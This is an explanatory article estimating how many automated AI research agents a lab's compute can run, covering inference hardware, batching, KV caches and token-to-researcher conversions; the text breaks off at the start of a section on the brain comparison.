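# What It Costs to Run Automated AI Researchers, and How Many a Compute Budget Buys

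## What is being counted and why compute sets the number

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that carries out AI research tasks with little or no human help. Today's systems do only part of the job, but OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how it uses its own models, OpenAI announced that it had reached a lesser goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction.

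Labs already have large numbers of agents. An agent is a running instance of a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or the scheduler that sends jobs to a cluster of chips. Agents run on the same chips that train models, and the stock of chips limits how many agents a lab can run. The number of automated researchers an organisation could have therefore depends on its computing power, or "compute".

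People want the number because of a possible feedback loop. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable AI systems, which then find further improvements. They also say that the evidence for such scenarios is limited and that a shortage of compute could dampen the effect. How strong the loop might be depends in part on how much research labour a given amount of compute can supply.

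### A day in a lab

Wei's *Dopamine cycles in AI research* describes a researcher's day as a loop. The researcher picks an experiment in the morning, writes the code, and then uses compute to get a result, which either fits expectations or causes confusion. Suppose a researcher suspects that adding worked solutions to the training data would make a model better at geometry. They train two small models, one with the extra data and one without, and watch both training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data) in case a chip fails or the numbers go wrong. Then they compare the scores and decide whether to test the idea at a larger scale.

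Much of the work around this loop is ordinary software engineering. Vorushin, writing about research engineers at labs such as Google DeepMind, lists servers, queues, caches and storage systems for training and test data.

The research group Epoch AI has tried to list all the tasks that make up AI R&D. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contains more than sixty, under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. OpenAI has used the list to sort the text its agents produce. In January 2026 most of that text was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text.

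Agents do some of these jobs much better than others. In *The jagged frontier*, the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeed on their own in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write the code that serves a model to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

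Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who all expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging, with people still analysing the results. They were right that monitoring would be one of the easier jobs to automate, but at OpenAI analysis now has a higher success rate than infrastructure work. Analysis may still not be the easier job for an agent, because researchers choose what to delegate and may hand over only the simple analyses. OpenAI itself warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise in its success rates (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*, 2026).

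Ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model. Infobae reports that, for Astra's November successor, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights.

### Tokens, compute and H100-equivalents

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, so a 75-word email is about 100 tokens. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. The user never sees those tokens but pays for them as output, so the bill for a one-line correction from an agent can include many thousands of tokens.

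Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. When someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, it uses chips in a data centre for a few seconds to produce the reply. An agent that spends the afternoon looking for a bug uses them for hours. Research labour comes only from what Chan and colleagues call "internal inference", which runs a company's own coding and research agents, and not from the inference the company sells to customers.

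Experiment compute is the computation used in the training runs and tests with which researchers try out ideas. Unlike human researchers, AI agents also need chips to think, so an automated lab has to divide its chips between running agents and running experiments.

Chips differ in power, so the usual unit for counting them is the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the theoretical number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

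H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated arithmetic speed, but how fast a chip produces tokens often depends on how fast it can move data in and out of memory. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore support different numbers of agents.

### Copying instead of hiring

To hire one more human researcher, a lab has to find the person, outbid rivals and wait. That person's decades of schooling can't be transferred to the next recruit. A trained model is a file of numbers that a lab can load onto more chips to get more workers with the same skills, all working around the clock. Dwarkesh points out in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every use.

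A lab can then buy headcount and change it quickly. OpenAI reallocated training chips in the week after it placed new security restrictions on its Astra model on August 7, 2026. The allotment to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the allotment to other models rose by enough to offset about 85% of the fall. These chips were running training jobs, not agents, but if researchers can find other uses for that much hardware in a week, a lab shouldn't need much longer to move chips from experiments to agents.

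Dwarkesh estimates that a leading lab's total compute grows about threefold a year, and he thinks limits on chip manufacturing make a faster pace hard to reach. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. They can't simply rent more on the short-term market, because they need secure premises for their models and customer data. "Within days" is therefore true of a lab that redirects chips it already controls, or a small organisation that buys tokens from someone else, but not of a leading lab that wants to double its total compute. Even so, threefold a year is far faster than any lab could expand its staff of experienced human researchers.

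### The chain from chips to researchers

A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that replaces one human researcher's work over the same period, on tasks the AI can do. One formula links it to hardware:

**researcher-equivalents = chips × tokens per chip ÷ tokens per unit of human work × share of work done correctly**

"Chips" means the H100-equivalents that a lab uses to run agents. If "tokens per chip" covers one day, "tokens per unit of human work" has to be the number of tokens an AI uses to do what one researcher does in a day. The last factor excludes failed work.

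Epoch AI has done most of this calculation for OpenAI in 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. It estimated the company's compute for running models at about 480,000 H100-equivalents and its tokens at about 19 trillion a day. It divided the daily tokens by the number needed for a day of human work and got 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It put the combined staff of the frontier labs at about 10,000, not all of them researchers.

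Epoch AI calls the seven million figure speculative. It covers only the tasks that the AI could do, which were far from the whole of anyone's job, and it doesn't separately adjust for failed work. It also counts all of OpenAI's inference chips, most of which were presumably being used to serve the public, so it describes what the company could have deployed if it had stopped serving customers.

The width of the interval is more informative than its middle. The figures below come from Epoch AI for the first three links and from OpenAI (November 2026) for the last.

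| Link in the chain | Low and high figures | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents (OpenAI's whole stock in 2025) | less than 2-fold |
| Tokens per chip | 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day from the same 480,000 H100-equivalents | 10-fold |
| Tokens per day of human work | 240,000 to 8 million | about 33-fold |
| Share of work done correctly | 25% to 79%, depending on the task | about 3-fold |

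The chips are the least uncertain link, although outsiders must estimate even those. The conversion from tokens to human work is by far the most uncertain. The low estimate is based on the speed of human thought, and the high one on the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that people had been timed doing. The two estimates measure rather different things, which is a reason to expect the gap to persist even with better data.

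The share of tasks done correctly looks fairly reliable by comparison, but it can include human work. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. A lab that counts such a task as a full success credits the agent with some of a person's work. An accurate count would subtract the time people spend on steering and checking, but no one has yet published the figures needed to do that.

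The formula also doesn't measure research output. It counts labour in researcher-equivalents, and labour produces findings only when there are experiments to test its ideas. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity for a similar reason: whatever agents do worst becomes the new bottleneck, and compute may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

### Three counts and two prices

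Much of the confusion in public discussion comes from treating three counts as one. The number of copies running is how many instances of a model are working at a given moment. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time, regardless of what it achieves. A researcher-equivalent measures work that a person would otherwise have had to do.

A hypothetical lab keeps 100 copies running day and night. In 24 hours they accumulate 2,400 hours of running time, or 300 eight-hour agent-workdays. If each agent does an hour of human work per hour, and half of that work is right, the lab has 150 researcher-equivalents. If the agents were four times as fast, it would have 600. If they instead ran at the original speed but spent nine tenths of their time waiting for training jobs to finish, it would have 15. The number of copies and the number of agent-workdays are the same in all three cases.

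OpenAI's best-known statistic, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026, measures how long agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, which does not mean three extra days of research or a quadrupling of OpenAI's research staff.

A similar distinction applies to money. The list price is what an outside customer pays per token, and the serving cost is what the owner of the model and the chips spends to produce that token. The two can differ widely. Dwarkesh guesses that Anthropic's margin on its Fable model is above 80%, up from 40% across the company in 2025. At an 80% margin, tokens with a list price of $100 cost $20 to produce, compared with $60 at a 40% margin. OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at list prices, and TechRadar calls the resulting sums "spending", which readers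 will easily mistake for the company's own costs.

Serving costs can also fall while list prices stay the same. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* cites OpenAI's statement in September that one of its models had helped improve the software that serves its products, cutting serving costs by 20%. A tally of agent use at list prices would not reflect that saving.

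For a lab that is short of chips, even the serving cost understates what an internal agent costs. The agent uses chip time that could have gone to a paying customer or an experiment, and the lab gives up the value of that other use.

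## From chips to tokens: how many agents a cluster can run at once

One chip can serve many agents at once. Nvidia has published results from AA-AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that counts how many coding agents a system can run while each gets about 30 tokens per second. An H200 chip ran 1.4 agents and the newer GB300 ran 57.5, although the GB300's rated arithmetic speed is only about two and a half times as high. Most of the gap comes from how the chips store and move data, and from the software they run.

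### Producing one token

The numbers that make up a trained model are its parameters, or weights. To produce a token, a chip multiplies weights by numbers that represent the text so far and adds up the results. Each weight in use needs one multiplication and one addition. If each of these counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, then:

**FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters**

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many blocks of weights for any one token, so the computation per token depends on the number of active parameters. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. At two operations per active parameter, a token takes about 64 billion operations. Referring back to earlier text takes additional operations, which increase with the length of the text.

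Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses this model as its example and runs it on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. At its peak rate of 720 million billion operations per second at 4-bit precision, the rack can do 64 billion operations in about 0.09 microseconds. But the chips must first fetch the weights from memory. At half a byte each, 32 billion weights come to 16 gigabytes. The rack's memory delivers at most 576 terabytes per second, so the fetch takes about 28 microseconds, some 300 times as long as the arithmetic. The next token depends on this one, so the chips can't start computing it until this one is finished, and they must then fetch the weights again.

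Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* describes the same imbalance in general terms. A chip generating text for only a few users does one or two operations for each byte it loads, though it is designed to do two or three hundred. The gap has been widening for years. Between Nvidia's A100 and its Rubin generation, low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times as fast, while memory became only 11 times as fast.

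### Sharing the weights among many users

The remedy is batching, in which the server fetches the weights once and uses them to compute the next token for every user in the batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens need different experts, so the server has to fetch nearly the whole model for a large batch. For Kimi K2.6 that is 500 gigabytes, which takes 0.87 milliseconds to fetch on the GB200 rack. Split among several hundred users, this is still far less time per user than a separate fetch for each.

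As a model processes text, it computes a set of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to generate every later token. The server stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid computing them again. Each agent has its own cache, which grows with every token, and the chips must read all of it to generate each new token. In Epoch AI's example, the cache for 8,500 tokens of context takes up about 280 megabytes.

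Reading input and writing output also strain the hardware differently. A model can read thousands of input tokens in parallel (engineers call this "prefill"), so each fetched weight does a lot of work and arithmetic sets the pace. It writes output one token at a time ("decode"), and there memory sets the pace. For a batch of *B* users who each submit 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, Epoch AI estimates the two kinds of work as follows:

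- **arithmetic:** about 1.5 × *B* milliseconds, two thirds of it for reading
- **moving data:** about 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds, nearly all of it for writing

A server can read one batch's input while it writes another's output, so the total time is roughly whichever of the two is longer. The formulas give these results for one rack:

| Users sharing the rack | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | What sets the pace |
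|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 | moving data |
| 435 | 920 | 400,000 | moving data |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 | both about equally |
| 1,740 | 380 | 667,000 | arithmetic |

Going from 100 users to 870 multiplies the rack's output by six and slows each user by only 30%. Beyond 870 users, total output stays the same and each user gets a smaller share. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, output stops growing at about 130 users, because longer inputs increase the arithmetic faster than the amount of data to move.

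Operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so a single fetch of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates the gain at about 3 times for writing and 1.6 to 2 times overall.

The speeds in the table are ideal. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same architecture. In the best fit, servers reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and each step included a 5-millisecond delay for communication between chips and other overheads. These losses cut the rack's estimated output with speculative decoding from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The fixed delay slows fast agents most, and it limits any agent to 200 steps per second, even with the rack to itself.

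Engineers often express such losses as utilisation, the share of a chip's rated arithmetic that it performs. Utilisation is about 0.3% in the single-user example above and can approach 65% for a full batch. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) assumed an average of 10% for OpenAI's public services in 2024 because batching customers' requests would be difficult. A lab has more control over its own agents, so it can queue their requests to fill its batches if it accepts that each agent will be slow.

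### 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones

Dean's forecast also contains the best-known calculation of this choice between running agents faster and running more of them. The forecast is part of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a leading company automates its own research during 2027, so its chips and model are predictions. Dean assumes 1,000 specialised chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second and the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s. They run a model with 10 trillion active parameters, each taking up half a byte.

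To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip:

1. The weights take up 5 terabytes. Dean sets aside another 1.8 for other purposes, which leaves 11 for KV caches.
2. Each copy has an average context of 20,000 tokens and needs about 25 gigabytes for its cache, so a chip has room for 440 copies and the cluster for 440,000.
3. For each step, a chip fetches 5 terabytes of weights and 11 of caches. At 720 terabytes per second it can do this 45 times a second, so every copy writes 45 tokens per second.

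To make the copies fast, the company spreads each instance of the model over ten chips and lets only ten copies share it. The cluster then runs 100 instances and 1,000 copies. Each step reads 5.3 terabytes from memory, because the caches for ten copies are small. The ten chips together can read 7,200 terabytes per second, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens per second.

| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
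|---|---|---|
| Copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second in total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

The fast copies work 30 times as quickly as the slow ones, but a cluster running them produces only about one fifteenth as many tokens in total. Suppose a debugging job takes a million tokens, with each step depending on the one before. A slow copy would take over six hours and a fast one about 12 minutes. If the lab has 440,000 unrelated bugs to fix, it would finish sooner with the slow copies.

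Intermediate settings seem to offer a much better tradeoff between speed and total output. For early 2027, Dean expects the company to use 4,000 such chips to run about 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. That is five times the slow copies' speed, but each chip's output falls by only about 13%. Chips that pool their memory don't each need a full set of weights, which frees bandwidth for the caches. This requires very fast links between the chips, and Dean says the forecast doesn't fully account for communication bottlenecks.

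### How the forecast compares with 2026 hardware

No single chip on sale comes close to Dean's. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, so it would take 90 of them to match the imaginary chip's bandwidth. A GB300 NVL72 rack comes close, with 20.7 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second, and about 1,250 racks would match the bandwidth of Dean's 1,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 21,000 of these racks by the end of 2025, so the amount of hardware in the calculation is now quite ordinary.

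The speeds are harder to believe. Dean's method counts only the movement of data, but arithmetic would limit speed just as much in the crowded setting. At 20 trillion operations per token, 19.8 million tokens per second need about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The 1,000 chips, equal to 100,000 H100s, can do about half that at 8-bit precision. If they run twice as fast at 4-bit precision, writing output would use all their arithmetic capacity, leaving none for reading input. At the 65% efficiency that Epoch AI found, each copy would write just under 30 tokens per second instead of 45.

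The fast setting looks further out of reach. It requires a step every 0.74 milliseconds, but the overhead alone is 5 milliseconds in Epoch AI's fit. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports results that the industry body MLCommons published in November for Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack. Each request got 31.9 tokens per second with 1,536 running at once, and 160.9 with five. Speed rose fivefold while total output fell to about one sixtieth, a much worse trade-off than Dean's thirtyfold speed for one fifteenth of the output. (If the lighter test used fewer chips, the loss per chip was smaller.) Wafer-sized chips that keep data next to the arithmetic units have far more bandwidth. Dean lists one with 21,000 terabytes per second, but only 44 gigabytes of memory.

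Dean's assumptions about the model and its work are also out of date, in ways that partly offset each other. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code.

| | Dean's assumption for 2027 | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 10 trillion | 32 billion (Kimi K2.6); 49 billion (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
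| Context | 20,000 tokens on average | 88,000 tokens (median request in Quilici and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek V4) |
| KV cache per token of context | about 1.25 megabytes | about 0.03 megabytes (Kimi K2.6) |

With contexts of 88,000 tokens and all else equal, Dean's chips would hold about 100,000 copies instead of 440,000. Smaller caches would let them hold more. Dean already assumes some compression, since uncompressed keys and values for a model of those dimensions would take about 250 gigabytes per copy, ten times the space allowed. Kimi K2.6 needs far less than Dean allows, partly because it compresses its cache heavily and is a much smaller model.

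The parameter counts are closer than they look. Dean's 10 trillion is a "dense-equivalent" figure, meant to reflect what a model costs to run, so it should be compared with a number between a model's active and total parameter counts. The largest open model that Quilici and colleagues tested, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion total parameters, and they place Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models in the same range. With the same memory, a lab could run more copies of a model that size than Dean's calculation allows, but it probably couldn't run any of them at 1,350 tokens per second.

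### Why agents are unusual customers

Agents take in far more text than they produce, whereas a chatbot asked for a recipe gets a short question and gives a longer answer. In Quilici and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek V4, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and the median reply only 413. The input is long because after each action, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test, the model receives the whole history of the session again, with the latest result at the end.

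Without a KV cache, the model would have to process an agent's full history again at every step. For an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, that comes to about 7 million tokens. If the server keeps the cache, the model processes each token once, for a total of about 119,000, or nearly sixty times fewer. If the server drops the cache just before the last step, the model has to process the whole history again, which roughly doubles the total.

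A cache hit means the chips don't have to process an agent's context again, but the cache still occupies memory, and the chips have to fetch it for every token they write. The cache for a Kimi K2.6 agent with 88,000 tokens of context takes up about 2.9 gigabytes. A GB300 rack can hold about 7,000 such caches alongside the model's weights. Once that space is full, another agent can join only if an existing agent's cache is moved elsewhere.

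Text that doesn't fit in a chip's fast memory usually goes to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper. In one of Quilici and colleagues' tests, B300 chips running 384 sessions at once had 91% of the text they needed in their own fast memory. B200 chips, which have less of it, had 73% there with 196 sessions, and nearly 20% more in the server's memory. A request can lose the benefit of this stored text if it is sent to the wrong chip. In a test with another model, MiniMax M3, the caches supplied only 28.8% of the text, out of a possible 96%, because sessions of up to 300,000 tokens were repeatedly sent to chips that didn't hold their history.

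WEKA's *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026) points out that a chip can be fully busy with this kind of repetition. WEKA, a storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on a server with eight B300 chips. With only the chips' own memory for caches, 60% of the reading repeated earlier work, according to Nexithon Technologies. Adding shared flash storage raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage. Its baseline had no overflow storage for caches, so an operator that already uses ordinary server memory for this should expect a smaller gain.

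Agents also spend time waiting, when they need no computation but still have a cache. AA-AgentPerf simulates short pauses, with a median of one second per tool call. During a pause that short, it makes sense to leave the cache in place while the chip works for other agents. A research agent that starts a training run may wait all night, in which case the server should move the cache to cheaper storage or delete it. Reprocessing the agent's history once in the morning takes little compute, but it would take a great deal if the agent checked on the run every few minutes and the server had to rebuild the cache each time.

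Some agents also start short-lived sub-agents, each with a fresh context. The server hasn't cached most of what these sub-agents need to read, so a burst of them can delay the other agents.

All this makes it hard to give a single figure for agents per chip. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, and 500 million if each had 128,000. Throughput per chip falls from about 5,800 tokens per second to 145. The estimate assumes that every request is new, so it overstates how much long contexts reduce throughput for an agent whose history is already cached.

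The choice of test matters as much. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gives 255 output tokens per second for a B200 running DeepSeek V4 Pro when each user gets 75 per second, so one chip serves three or four users. Each request in that test includes 8,000 new tokens that the model must process. In AA-AgentPerf, a GB300 runs 57.5 agents at once with the same model, but these agents are slower, reuse most of their text and pause between steps.

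### A better unit than arithmetic speed

H100-equivalents measure only a chip's arithmetic performance. In November 2026, Epoch AI released an alternative measure for serving models, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) extends the index to memory and communication between chips.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (ixbt.com, 2026) describes an index that estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already cached and about 1,000 new ones. The estimate depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, links to other chips, and support for low-precision numbers.

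By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, but its rated 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Comparing the chips by FLOP/s understates the GB300's capacity about tenfold. A lab that replaced 100,000 H100s with the same number of GB300s would have 250,000 H100-equivalents by the usual FLOP/s count, but could run as many agents as about 2.5 million H100s.

Memory explains much of the difference, because the weights take up a fixed amount and only the rest is available for agents. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total and eight H200s have 1,128. A model with 500 gigabytes of weights leaves 140 gigabytes free on the H100s and 628 on the H200s, so the H200s have 1.8 times the memory but about 4.5 times the room for caches. Links between chips matter too. In the index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although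 both use the same silicon.

The index is calculated from chip specifications and doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the calculated figure. If every chip fell short by half, the ratios between them would still hold, but older chips may fall short by more. Quilici and colleagues found that the H100's generation runs Kimi K3 poorly, partly because engineers haven't tuned the software for that combination. The index puts the GB300 at 8 times an H200, while the ratio in AA-AgentPerf was 41, though with much shorter contexts. For a lab running new models, the advantage of new chips could therefore be larger than the index suggests.

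The move to the GB300 was an unusually large step. The next one, to the Vera Rubin generation, is about 2.2 times per chip in the index. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* gives Nvidia's own preliminary result for Kimi K3 as more than tenfold, but that is throughput per watt at one response speed. Such a ratio can be very large if the chosen speed is close to the older chip's limit, where that chip can serve very few users.

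Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents is also growing faster than arithmetic across the whole stock of chips. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200 and GB300, supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only half of its peak arithmetic. Training runs process huge batches and depend much more on arithmetic, so a GB300's advantage over an H100 is probably far smaller for experiments than for agents. A lab that owns both would usually do better to run its agents on the GB300s and use the H100s for experiments small enough to fit on them.

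## From tokens to researcher-equivalents: three ways to convert

To convert the tokens its chips can produce into researchers, a lab has to estimate how many tokens replace a day of a researcher's work. It can base the estimate on how fast people think, how many tokens an AI uses on tasks that take humans a known amount of time, or how much computation a human brain performs. In October 2025, Epoch AI applied all three methods to OpenAI's computing power and got estimates ranging from about 100,000 to 80 million workers.

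### The conversions

The thinking-speed method treats a person as a producer of tokens. People think much more than they say or write, so Epoch AI used an estimate of the speed of thought, 380 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, this gives:

**380 words × 480 minutes ÷ 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day**

The task method compares people and AI on the same work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. On software tasks that take a person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such tasks would therefore take between 800,000 and 8 million tokens.

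The brain method uses operations rather than tokens. It divides the number of operations the chips perform each second by an estimate for the human brain, here 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

The calculation went as follows:

1. **Compute:** OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. At full speed these could do roughly 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch AI assumed that they achieved 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which gives about 10²⁵.
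2. **Tokens, from compute:** Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. That allows roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
3. **Tokens, from usage:** ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and a quarter as many again for software developers' use brings the total to 20 trillion.
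4. **Combined figure:** A mixture of the two estimates has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reported 980 trillion for the whole of July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so the figure is plausible.

| Method | What one worker needs | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens a day | about 80 million |
| Tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
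| Brain | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | about 116,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two token methods to get its median of 7 million workers. This implies 2.7 million tokens per workday, close to the middle of the task method's range. The 90% interval, from 400,000 to about 300 million workers, is wider than the methods' own results partly because the total number of tokens is also uncertain. At 240,000 tokens each, 300 million workers would need 72 trillion tokens a day, while 400,000 workers at 8 million each would need only 3.2 trillion.

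Epoch AI describes the brain method's result as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures give a ratio of about 60. Spread over a day, 10²⁵ operations come to 1.16 × 10²⁰ per second, enough for 116,000 brains, while Epoch AI's estimate is 7 million. A fair comparison reduces the ratio to about 20, because the token methods count people who work eight hours a day, whereas these brains run day and night and do the work of about 350,000 such people.

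The estimate of 7 million is now mainly of historical interest, and multiplying it by the growth in OpenAI's chips would not give a current figure. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5, and newer chips produce many more tokens for the same rated computing performance. Usage has shifted from chat messages of a few thousand tokens to agents with much longer contexts, which reduce the number of tokens a chip can generate. Agents can also do a wider range of work. At OpenAI, their unaided success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October.

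### How fast people think

Other estimates of the speed of thought differ widely from 380 words a minute. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated that someone typing 120 words a minute conveys only 10 bits of information per second, and they got the same figure for championship video game players, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection*. At the other extreme, Korba (1990) found that people solving problems used highly abbreviated inner speech, equivalent to more than 4,000 spoken words a minute when expanded in full.

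*AI 2027*, the scenario described in the last section, contains an estimate specifically for AI researchers. Dean expects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 500 words per second, or 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its compute. The two speeds imply that people think at 10 words per second.

| Basis for the human rate | Words per minute | Tokens in eight hours | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
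|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 120 | 77,000 | 250 million |
| Epoch AI's 2025 estimate | 380 | 240,000 | 80 million |
| *AI 2027* | 600 | 380,000 | 50 million |
| Inner speech written out in full | 4,000 | 2.6 million | 7 million |

The last row matches Epoch AI's combined median only by coincidence. It isn't obvious whether an AI's tokens are more like the words people type or the inner speech Korba tried to measure. A reasoning model writes out most of its intermediate steps, which suggests using the higher rate.

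Even if we could measure human thinking speed perfectly, we still wouldn't know how much a token of AI output is worth. Epoch AI notes that in translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. On a research problem, an agent may write 240,000 tokens without making progress, yet by the thinking-speed method they would still count as a day's work. Dean's forecast avoids the problem by assuming that the copies are superintelligent. If so, a million of them at 50 times human speed would do at least as much thinking as 150 million people working eight-hour days.

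### How many tokens a task takes

The task method is better in this respect, because the person and the AI have to produce a result that passes the same test. But the answer depends heavily on which tokens one counts. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed quotes figures for RE-Bench, a set of problems in AI research engineering. An eight-hour agent run used an average of 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 38 million runs if they were all output, but only about 640,000 if they included input in the same proportion.

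Counting all the input greatly overstates the work, since most input is usually cached, while leaving it out ignores the memory the cache occupies. Chip time would be a better measure than either. From another METR study, caseymilkweed calculates that $80 of model use did about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost twice as much per hour, so an hour of expert work takes about half an H100-hour. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 chips could have done the work of 2.9 million people, near the bottom of the task method's range. The calculation treats list prices as chip costs. If half of the list price were profit, the result would double.

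An eight-hour agent run is also not equivalent to eight hours of human research. METR (2026) reports that on RE-Bench, agents beat people when both had small time budgets and lost to them when both had large ones.

Epoch AI's calculation assumes that a day's work takes eight times as many tokens as an hour's. This would be right for eight separate one-hour tasks, but research includes longer ones. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated from a METR chart that GPT-5 costs about nine times as much per human hour on two-hour tasks as on 45-minute tasks. The true increase is probably smaller, because Ord divides the spending limit for each task by the length of task on which the agent succeeds half the time, and the limit also has to cover much longer tasks that the agent sometimes completes. A typical success costs far less than the limit. Ord also suspects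 that the chart overstates the prices of OpenAI's models. Still, a rate measured on one-hour tasks is a doubtful basis for estimates for projects that last weeks.

If an AI never completes a certain kind of task, we can't count the tokens it needs for that task. The average therefore covers only the work that the AI can do. Suppose agents can write and launch an experiment but can't tell whether the result is worth pursuing. A lab with a million of them could do the coding of many researchers, but it couldn't rely on the agents to choose the next experiment.

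### What the brain comparison assumes

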